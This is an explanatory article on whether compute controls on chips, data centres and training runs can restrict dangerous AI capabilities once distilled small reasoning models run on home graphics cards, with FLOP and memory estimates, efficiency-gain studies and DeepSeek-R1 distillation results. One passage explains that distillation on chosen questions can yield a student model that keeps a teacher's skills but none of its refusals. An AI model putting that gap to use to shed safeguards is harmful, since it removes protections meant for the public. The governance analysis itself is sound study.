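# Whether compute controls can restrict powerful AI when small distilled models run on home computers

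## What compute controls, distillation and small reasoning models are

Compute controls are rules that govern artificial intelligence through computing power, meaning the chips, the data centres that house them, the cloud services that rent them out, and the amount of calculation used to train a model. They rely on the fact that frontier models, the most capable at any date, take so much computing power to train that only a few dozen organisations in the world can attempt it. Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can then run on a gaming graphics card at home, where no practical control reaches. If distillation passes on dangerous capabilities, controls on chips and data centres may restrict much less than their designers intended.

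In this field, "compute" can mean either the hardware or the amount of calculation a task uses. The unit for the amount is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens this amount to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's rating in FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

### Why compute became the point of control

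To build a model, a developer needs data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating compute. Data and algorithms are information, and so is a trained model, which is a large file. Once they are published, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place, and while one person uses its full capacity, nobody else can use it.

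Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of computing hardware that make it easier to control. First, large installations are easy to detect. A cluster of 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Second, whoever holds the chips can exclude a user by cutting the connection. Third, chips have published specifications, so a regulator can calculate how much computing power an actor has. Fourth, very few firms make advanced chips. By their figures, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for these chips in 2020, NVIDIA designed over 90% of data-centre graphics chips, and the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines on which TSMC depends.

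Those market shares are some years old, and Google's in-house chips and Huawei's now matter more than they did. Outsiders with no legal powers can still estimate chip shipments and data-centre capacity. On its page *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, and the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the world's largest AI data centre. Sastry and colleagues concede that outsiders can't easily see what work a data centre is doing, since most large ones run ordinary business computing.

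A control can act at several places along the way from factory to finished model:

- At the sale of a chip, a government can demand an export licence, as the United States does for sales to China.
- At the data centre, it can make owners report where their large clusters are and how powerful they are.
- At the cloud provider, it can require checks on who is renting, much as banks must check their customers.
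- At the training run, it can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to the model. The European Union's AI Act has one.

Some of these controls are much stronger than others. Refusing a licence stops a buyer from getting hardware, while a compute threshold usually stops nothing by itself. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

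Nearly all of these controls apply to training. *Beyond Training* (2026) says that compute governance as now practised "is a governance of training." A single copy of a finished model needs little hardware, and copies spread, so Sastry and colleagues argued that regulators could never find every computer running one and should act earlier, while the model was still expensive to produce. This is a good argument for acting before a model exists, but it also implies that the controls weaken once the model file is circulating.

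Compute controls leave out home computers partly on purpose. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They saw this as an advantage, because controls that narrow would leave ordinary people's computers and privacy alone, and they recommended excluding consumer hardware as far as possible.

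### How much compute a training run takes

A language model is a very long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns by predicting text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the rule of thumb that almost everyone still uses:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

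Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which matches the figure in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). If one H100 runs at 30% of its peak speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume in their cost estimate, it can finish the job in under five days.

The rule is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of training emissions, gives a range of 5 to 8 for the constant, depending on architecture. Estimates also tend to cover only the final training run, leaving out failed experiments and later refinements. A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 10²³ FLOP as typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on large datasets, about 800 times the figure in the example above. By the formula, that model would have been trained on about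 17 trillion tokens.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The formula needs one correction for most of today's largest open models. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so only 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active at a time. It does as much arithmetic per token as a dense 13-billion-parameter model, but the machine must store all 47 billion parameters.

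Estimates of training compute should therefore use the number of active parameters, as Epoch AI's do. For example, GLM-5 is an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to the technical report *GLM-5* (2026), it has 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Six times 40 billion times 28.5 trillion gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count instead would give 1.3 × 10²⁶, almost 19 times too much, which could put the model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

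At the H100 speed assumed above, 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take one chip about 730 years, or ten thousand chips about 27 days. Compute controls can restrict this kind of training because, in practice, training such a model from scratch requires a large cluster, and large clusters are visible.

### Distillation

Distillation avoids most of that cost by training one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, a developer has the teacher answer a set of questions, then trains the student to predict those answers token by token. A developer who has the teacher's parameters can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. An outsider who rents access to the teacher usually gets only the text.

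Stated formally, as in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026), training looks for student parameters φ such that

E[ d(S_φ(x), T(x)) ] ≤ ε

Here x is a question from some chosen collection, T(x) is the teacher's response, S_φ(x) is the student's, d measures how far apart they are, and ε is the average gap the developer will accept. The condition covers only behaviour on the chosen questions. If the questions are all about chemistry and none of them tests whether the teacher refuses dangerous requests, a student can satisfy the condition perfectly and refuse nothing. The paper calls this a "capability–governance asymmetry". The definition alone implies that this can happen, but only experiments can measure how large the asymmetry is in real models.

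The compute needed for distillation is easy to estimate. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) measured the energy used in distilling a 32-billion-parameter teacher into students of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including the energy used by the teacher. By the rule of thumb, the teacher uses about 64 billion operations to generate each token (two per parameter). Training on that token takes 78 billion operations for the largest student but only 6 billion for the smallest, so when the student is very small, the teacher uses most of the compute. Either way, the total is modest. Distilling the 13-billion-parameter student on a billion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly what the toy model above needed.

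Distillation takes little compute because it starts from models that others have already trained. The teacher already exists, and the student is usually a finished model that a company has trained and released. Further training of an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which lists distillation among the ways a developer might reach comparable capability while staying under a threshold.

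### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace, before it answers. The course provider BlueDot Impact dates these models to OpenAI's o series in 2024 and describes the change as a shift of computing effort from training to inference, the running of a finished model. Developers can get better answers without making a model larger by letting it work longer on each question.

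This matters for compute controls in two ways. First, reasoning traces are good training data because a student model that learns from them sees the working as well as the result. Second, compute used at inference isn't counted in any measure of training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also points out this gap in current thresholds.

Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026 by the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen team, is an example of a small reasoning model. Anyone can download this dense, 27-billion-parameter model. It reasons before answering unless the user turns reasoning off, and it has three levels of effort. For hard tasks, Qwen recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning. Generating that many tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at two operations per parameter per token, excluding the extra compute needed to handle long texts. GLM-5's training run took nearly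 500 million times as much. For a home user, the main drawback of long reasoning is the wait.

### What fits on a home computer

Memory is the tighter limit at home. For a model to run at a useful speed, all its parameters should fit in the graphics card's memory, and the best gaming cards have 32 GB. Developers usually release parameters as 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, which shrinks the file in proportion but loses some accuracy. The memory needed, in gigabytes, is the number of parameters in billions times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

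| Parameters | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Fits a 32 GB card at 4 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | Yes |
| 40 billion | 80 GB | 40 GB | 20 GB | Yes |
| 750 billion | 1,500 GB | 750 GB | 375 GB | No |

Published figures are close to the formula's estimates. FriendliAI hosts an 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B that takes up 28.3 GB, slightly more than the formula gives, probably because such files keep some parts at higher precision. The hardware calculator on ApX's *Qwen 3.8 27B* page puts the 4-bit version at about 17 GB, including working memory for a text of about 8,000 tokens, which leaves plenty of memory to spare.

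Long reasoning traces take up more memory because the model stores data for every token it has read or written. At 262,144 tokens, this data would probably take about 16 GB, bringing the total to about 31 GB. ApX's figure of 256 KB per token would put the data alone at 64 GB, too much for the card, but that figure fits a model in which all 64 layers store this data, and Qwen describes only 16 that do. A 32 GB card would therefore handle ordinary use comfortably but have little memory to spare on the longest traces.

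The bottom row of the table also corresponds to a real model, GLM-5's successor *GLM-5.3*, which has 753 billion parameters. (SemiAnalysis finds the same total in the files of GLM-5.2, though the developer states 744 billion for the family.) At 4 bits per parameter, the parameters alone would fill twelve gaming cards. At the full 16 bits, the model needs at least sixteen of NVIDIA's H200 data-centre chips, according to the estimate on ApX's *GLM-5.3* page. The mixture-of-experts design doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the router may select any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded. Someone willing to accept slow answers could keep the file in the main memory of a big workstation. The barrier to running the model is therefore money and speed, and it is much lower than the barrier to training it.

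### Three aims a control may have

"Can compute controls restrict powerful AI?" runs together three aims, and the answer may differ for each.

One aim of compute controls is to limit who can train a frontier model, and the case for them is strongest here. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting enough cloud capacity for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, far more than any small actor (a person, group or firm that cannot afford to train a frontier model) could pay. They also noted that any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year, while the frontier itself gets more expensive. A control could therefore keep small actors from training frontier models for years, even as the previous year's frontier abilities spread to models it doesn't cover.

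Another goal of compute controls is to limit who can possess a given capability, however far the frontier has advanced. Small distilled models undermine this goal. Sastry and colleagues wrote that, for models that need little compute, controls would be unable to "reliably 'reach'" the hardware sufficient to create or run a few copies, and that other policies would have to deal with them. BlueDot Impact defends the exemption for consumer chips by comparing them to americium, a radioactive material that governments license strictly in large quantities but allow in household smoke detectors. The amount in one house is harmless, so the comparison fails for any capability that can run on a single graphics card and do serious harm.

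The last aim is to limit who can use a capability at scale, which takes far more compute than running one copy of a model. With a model of GLM-5's size, a 10,000-token answer takes about three seconds of one H100's time at the speed assumed earlier. A trillion tokens, enough for a hundred million such answers, would take that chip eight and a half years, so producing them quickly requires many chips or a cloud account. A small actor with a downloaded model may therefore have a capability that no chip rule can take away, but still need a cloud provider to use it on a million people at once.

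## Theory: how efficiency gains bring a capability within reach of small actors

Compute controls can keep a capability from small actors only while producing it takes a lot of compute, and the amount needed falls every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from this example and builds a simple model of who gets a capability and when. It concludes that oversight of the largest developers can deal with the worst risks, "at least for a time."

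### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, a developer's money buys operations, and operations buy performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h turns that money into operations and depends on hardware prices, and f_a turns operations into performance and depends on algorithms. Both functions improve over time. Performance means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, and it appears once performance passes a certain level.

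When efficiency improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Each actor also gets more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Suppose a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed yearly budget, and none can yet train a model with some dangerous capability X. As efficiency rises, the large developer gets X first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has X, the large developer has much more capable models and may have found a more dangerous capability.

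So dangerous capabilities should appear first among a few developers whom a government can identify, and reach everyone else later. A compute control can lengthen that delay by limiting how much compute an actor can buy. It does not directly limit algorithmic efficiency (f_a), which most estimates show improving faster than hardware.

The model relies on some assumptions that Pilz and colleagues later relax. One is that spending stays constant, but training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Another is that everyone has the same algorithms, but frontier developers now publish little about theirs. Rising spending and unpublished algorithms both lengthen the leaders' head start. A third assumption is that people only use models they have trained themselves, and dropping it shortens the head start a great deal.

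### Do large developers meet the dangers first?

Large developers will probably be the first to discover dangerous capabilities in general-purpose models, but Pilz and colleagues give an exception in a footnote. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth as much as the language model GPT-3. A good gaming card can do that much arithmetic in about two weeks. They warn that such biological design tools could matter a great deal for weapons. If a specialised scientific model turns out to be dangerous, there is no reason to expect a large developer to find out first.

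A head start is also wasted if nobody notices it. Without rigorous testing, a developer may learn what a model can do only after releasing it, from users, some of whom are malicious.

Then there is the matter of whether the lead lasts. Pilz and colleagues observed that it shrinks wherever performance hits a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and no amount of extra compute now buys a meaningful advantage. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turned this observation into a theorem. They compare a developer whose effective compute grows by a factor b each year with a poorer one whose effective compute grows by a smaller factor a, through shared progress in chips and algorithms alone. If P(C) is performance at effective compute C, and both start at C₀, the gap after t years is

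P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

They call a measure of performance "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it doesn't. Every measure with an upper limit is meek. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow (the proof needs a mild condition on the curve's shape).

For many capabilities, the gap between a leader and a follower can shrink on one measure and persist on another. By the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use, halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times more training compute. Suppose a leader has 90 times the compute of a follower and gets 99% of steps right, while the follower gets 98% right. Few users would care about that difference on single steps. But the length of task a model can finish at a given reliability is roughly proportional to one over its error rate per step, so the leader can handle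 tasks twice as long. If both models cut their error rates tenfold, the gap in their scores shrinks to 0.1 percentage points, but the leader can still handle tasks twice as long.

The right measure of a dangerous capability depends on the harm. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that much of the harm may come once a model crosses a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. A better guide adds little after that. For such capabilities, they write, compute controls work as "a delay rather than a permanent ceiling." A compute advantage can last when the harm depends on how many targets an attacker can hit, or how fast an attack moves against defenders who adapt, because neither has an obvious upper limit. These two cases roughly match the difference between possessing a capability and using it at scale.

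The theorem doesn't establish when the gap will narrow, though. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap on a meek measure usually widens first, so for years it could look to a regulator as if the leaders were pulling away.

### How fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

How long a delay lasts depends mainly on how much f_a improves each year, and published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gave an early estimate. It found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, a 2024 Epoch AI study estimated a threefold improvement a year.

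Epoch's newer figure of about sixfold comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, go out of date quickly, so they combined 38 of them into a single scale on which 179 models each get one capability score. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute when algorithms are held fixed, and b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, assuming that models within a family differ only in scale. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, each year.

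That calculation depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, because a student's training compute understates the compute it took to produce it. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring the quality of algorithms, but less sense for estimating how much compute a small actor needs, since that actor can use a teacher that somebody else has paid for.

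Aaron Scher argues for a much higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher used a simpler method, starting with a series of capability levels on another combined benchmark score. For each level, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, drew a line through them and measured its slope. The weighted average across levels was about 60-fold a year. This estimate includes distilled models and gains from reasoning training.

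Scher's best guess is lower, at 20-fold with a range of 2 to 200, and the median slope was only 16. Some of the lines pass through very few models, and at one level the slope came to 30,000-fold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho that compares all these estimates, gives a more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that would be a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, but it is more likely that xAI's run was inefficient.

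*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) raises a different kind of objection. The researchers trained small models, removing one innovation at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed, rather than comparing released models. Together, the innovations they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76. The 2024 Epoch study had found a factor of 22,000 for roughly the same period, 2012 to 2023.

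They argue that most of the missing factor comes from gains that grow with the size of the training run. The biggest comes from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models. In their experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they moved to a stricter performance target. When they extrapolate this advantage to the scale of a large 2023 run and combine it with the gain from a better rule for balancing model size against data, the total reaches 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the whole period may be only twentyfold, which is less than the gain from better hardware.

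If this is right, much of the measured progress never reached small developers, and it won't recur for anyone who already uses a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year when they compare it with LSTMs. The same series doesn't improve at all when they compare it with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of two.

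However, the experiments used only tiny models, with under 30 million parameters. Epoch AI objects that the conclusion requires extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. It also objects that the experiments barely examine data and leave out post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoning model.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, filled part of that gap. They trained models using the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, in different combinations, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15 (less than the product of the two), or 1.57 per year. This is the most direct evidence about small runs, but the study too leaves out synthetic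 data and post-training, and it uses fairly easy tests.

These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Someone training a model from scratch on a small budget should probably expect gains closer to the low figures. Someone who can train on a stronger model's answers, or start from someone else's trained model, should expect gains closer to the high ones. Epoch AI's best guess for the gain across all kinds of training compute is tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, and it presents even these figures as rough.

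Compute controls might also change the rate of efficiency gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding but suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that favour large scale because they were scaling up. A developer with 100,000 chips has little reason to look for tricks that only help on ten. If a control made large runs impossible, more researchers would presumably look for those tricks, and some would help small actors too.

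### From 10²⁵ FLOP to one gaming card

Suppose a capability currently takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about one and a half times GLM-5's estimated total. One gaming card working nonstop delivers about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP a year, or 80 trillion operations a second. The capability is then about 4,000 times out of reach. If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, a year-long run on the card becomes sufficient after

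years = ln(4,000) / ln(g)

Hardware is improving too. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The last column of the table assumes that gaming cards improve at the same rate, but they may not, because the figure is based on spending on AI chips.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Where the figure comes from | Years, better software only | Years, with better hardware |
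|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, small runs | 18.4 | 9.8 |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to large runs | 11.2 | 7.3 |
| 3 | Epoch AI's 2024 study | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 2.0 | 1.8 |

How soon a small actor can reach a capability depends far more on the rate of efficiency gains than on the starting gap. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, using ten cards instead of one saves only 1.3 years. Some small actors can also spend more than a hobbyist. At the cloud price that Sastry and colleagues estimated, $100,000 buys at most 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute needed. At the same sixfold rate, that gap closes in about two and a half years.

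This assumes that the yearly gain holds steady and applies to runs thousands of times smaller than the ones that produced the estimate. The bottom rows are especially doubtful. By the rule of thumb for training compute, 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP is enough to train a 2-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens. A model that small may never have some of the capabilities people worry about, however good the algorithms get.

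GPT-2, one of the best language models of 2019, has since come within an individual's reach. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training it that year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, notes that Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year, a rate near the top of the table. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 and better data for a factor of 8, with better algorithms and engineering making up the rest.

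For a regulator, the steady fall in the compute needed for a capability may be a bigger problem than the date when a single gaming card is enough. If 10²⁵ FLOP produces a capability this year, then at a sixfold annual gain 1.7 × 10²⁴ produces it next year and 2.8 × 10²³ the year after. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that anyone monitoring compute to detect such training must either keep expanding what they monitor or monitor very broadly from the start. New hardware controls could also arrive late. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become common enough to matter. At a sixfold annual gain, a single gaming card will be able to produce the capability before then.

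### Why possession comes sooner than training

The table gives the date when a small actor could train a model with the capability, but running a model that someone else has trained takes much less compute. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens, close to the amount used for GLM-5, would take about 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or nearly 2,000 years on the gaming card above. The same card can run the model the day someone else releases it.

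The access effect then hardly matters, because everyone can have the capability as soon as one company with a large cluster releases the model. Pilz and colleagues treat the release of parameters as an irreversible way around the whole investment barrier. Theft would also get around it. Whether small actors get the capability therefore depends on how soon anyone can fit it into a model small enough for a home computer and whether that model is released or stolen, and limits on what small actors can buy affect neither.

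Progress in running models is more relevant to the first of these than progress in training them. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, estimates this progress from the prices that companies charge for running open-weight models. Anyone can host such a model, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls about threefold a year. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of this. As the best models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, and each year a small model reaches a score that used to require a large one.

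According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and needed 3% of the compute. Fogelson and colleagues report that smaller and cheaper open models have often matched expensive proprietary ones in under a year, much sooner than any date in the table.

Epoch AI points out that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper but does not by itself produce higher ones. If controls slow progress at the frontier, small models will be distilled from weaker models and will also improve more slowly. Controls on large training runs can therefore delay the capabilities that reach home users, even though they can do little about the lag between a frontier model and its small copy.

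### What a delay is good for

The best defence of a global system of chip controls that delays a capability's spread by only a few years is that society can use the time. Pilz and colleagues call the interval between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the critical period. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar argument in 2025 under the name "adaptation buffers". She thinks it is a mistake to try to stop a capability from ever spreading, but that the period after the frontier reaches it gives everyone else warning of what is coming.

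*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and others, 2024) describes how to use the warning. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. A society can make a harmful use harder to attempt, defend against it once someone tries, or repair the damage afterwards, all without knowing who has the model.

Pilz and colleagues argue that a government that learns early that models can help design pathogens can require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, or control laboratory equipment. If models learn to find software flaws, the leading developers can use theirs to find and fix the flaws before weaker models spread. Even where performance has reached a ceiling, large developers can run many more copies for defence than an attacker can run. All this depends on the developers testing their models and telling governments what they find,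 so Pilz and colleagues want governments to set up ways to share that information and to require thorough evaluations.

How well this works depends on the danger. Software is a favourable case because a patch can quickly reach millions of machines, though many others are never patched. Biology looks worse. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on finding a cure, but it requires laws in many countries. Two years would be very little time to put those in place, though seven might be enough.

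A delay also helps only if people use it to prepare defences. The critical period begins when a capability first appears, so a developer who misses the capability in testing, or keeps quiet about it, leaves outsiders less time to prepare. Releasing the model's parameters immediately leaves them almost none. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend that developers give vetted researchers controlled access instead. Where defence looks hopeless, they think governments may need ways to stop the capability from being developed, such as moratoria on particular lines of research.

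### What if a future method needs little compute?

All of these arguments depend on new capabilities continuing to appear first in large training runs, which Byrnes doubts. Byrnes argues that language models have gained less from better learning algorithms than most people think, probably less than tenfold since 2018 apart from the Transformer itself. But Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually. It would not rely on training data for its abilities, and an efficient version would "require very little compute" to go from a blank start to general intelligence. The human brain is the natural example, since it runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less text than any language model.

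If that happened, the first step of Pilz and colleagues' model would not hold, because large developers would have no special advantage in discovering the method. Anyone who read about it could use it, so there might be no critical period. The training run would fall below any compute threshold, and regulators would have to monitor consumer hardware, which Sastry and colleagues wanted to leave alone.

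One reply is that large gains at low compute are hard to find. Epoch AI asks why researchers haven't already found them if they are easy to find. It acknowledges that automated AI researchers might succeed where people have failed, which is a serious qualification now that the leading companies are handing more of their research to AI.

Another reply comes from the finding that gains depend on scale. Some of the best ideas look unremarkable in small experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute would therefore make it harder to discover new algorithms, as well as to benefit from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of this as a formula:

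capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute. If this is right, an algorithmic breakthrough is harmless when the developer has only a home computer.

However, the formula is drawn from the history of language models, so it doesn't really answer Byrnes's prediction, which is about a different kind of AI. A method that needs little compute to train would also need little to test, so Byrnes expects researchers to improve it much faster. The evidence on either side is thin. Byrnes admits to having no experience training language models and says their history is not strong evidence about what comes next.

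Dangerous capabilities might become possible to produce with little compute, which is a better argument against relying on compute controls alone than against having them. The controls allow some time to prepare as long as these capabilities keep coming from large training runs. If a method that needs little compute appears, they will probably allow none, and the only preparations that still help will be those that work no matter who has the model, such as DNA screening and patched software.

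## Training experiments: what a small model learns from a large one

Training experiments since early 2025 show that a small model can learn most of a large model's skill at maths and competitive programming by training on its reasoning traces. Factual knowledge and the ability to carry out long tasks transfer less well. Almost anyone who can rent a few data-centre chips can afford this training, but only because other companies have already trained the large model and the model that the small one starts from.

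### The distillation procedure

The best-documented examples are six student models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 together with its large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how it made them.

DeepSeek first chose questions, mostly ones whose answers a computer can check. The final set of examples includes about 395,000 maths problems, 211,000 programming problems, and 20,000 science and logic problems. The remaining 178,000 or so are general requests, such as writing, translation and factual questions.

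DeepSeek then had the teacher, a version of R1 from partway through its training, answer each reasoning question several times, and saved the full traces. It kept only correct answers. Where simple rules couldn't judge an answer, an earlier model compared it with a reference solution. DeepSeek also dropped traces that were hard to read, for example because they mixed languages. Adding the general requests brought the total to 804,745 examples, with an average length of 5,355 tokens.

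The students began as open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned each one, meaning that it continued the model's training on the new examples, for two or three passes through the data. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, write the quantity that this kind of training minimises as

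loss = −Σ log P_S(r, y | x)

Here x is a question, r is the teacher's reasoning trace, y is its answer, and P_S is the probability the student assigns to that trace and answer. The formula uses only text that the teacher wrote, so the method also works with a proprietary model if its owner lets customers see the reasoning.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning. The student attempts new questions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. DeepSeek left this step out but noted that it could improve the students substantially.

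### What DeepSeek's students learned

The scores below are percentages. AIME is an American maths competition with 30 problems, MATH-500 is a set of somewhat easier competition problems, GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
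| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The 32-billion-parameter student got 91% of its teacher's AIME score with a twentieth of the parameters. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up 16 GB, so it fits on a gaming card. Smaller students did worse, by amounts that varied between tests. The smallest still solved 84% of the MATH-500 problems but scored only 34% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%. The starting model also mattered. A Llama student with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0 on AIME, slightly below the Qwen student with 32 billion.

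To test whether the students needed a teacher, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0 on AIME and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled version scored 72.6 and 57.2. Reinforcement learning probably also took more compute than distillation. Each step used 512 answers. If they averaged 8,000 tokens, generating and training on them took about 10²² FLOP, roughly eight times as much as one pass of fine-tuning on 800,000 traces of that length.

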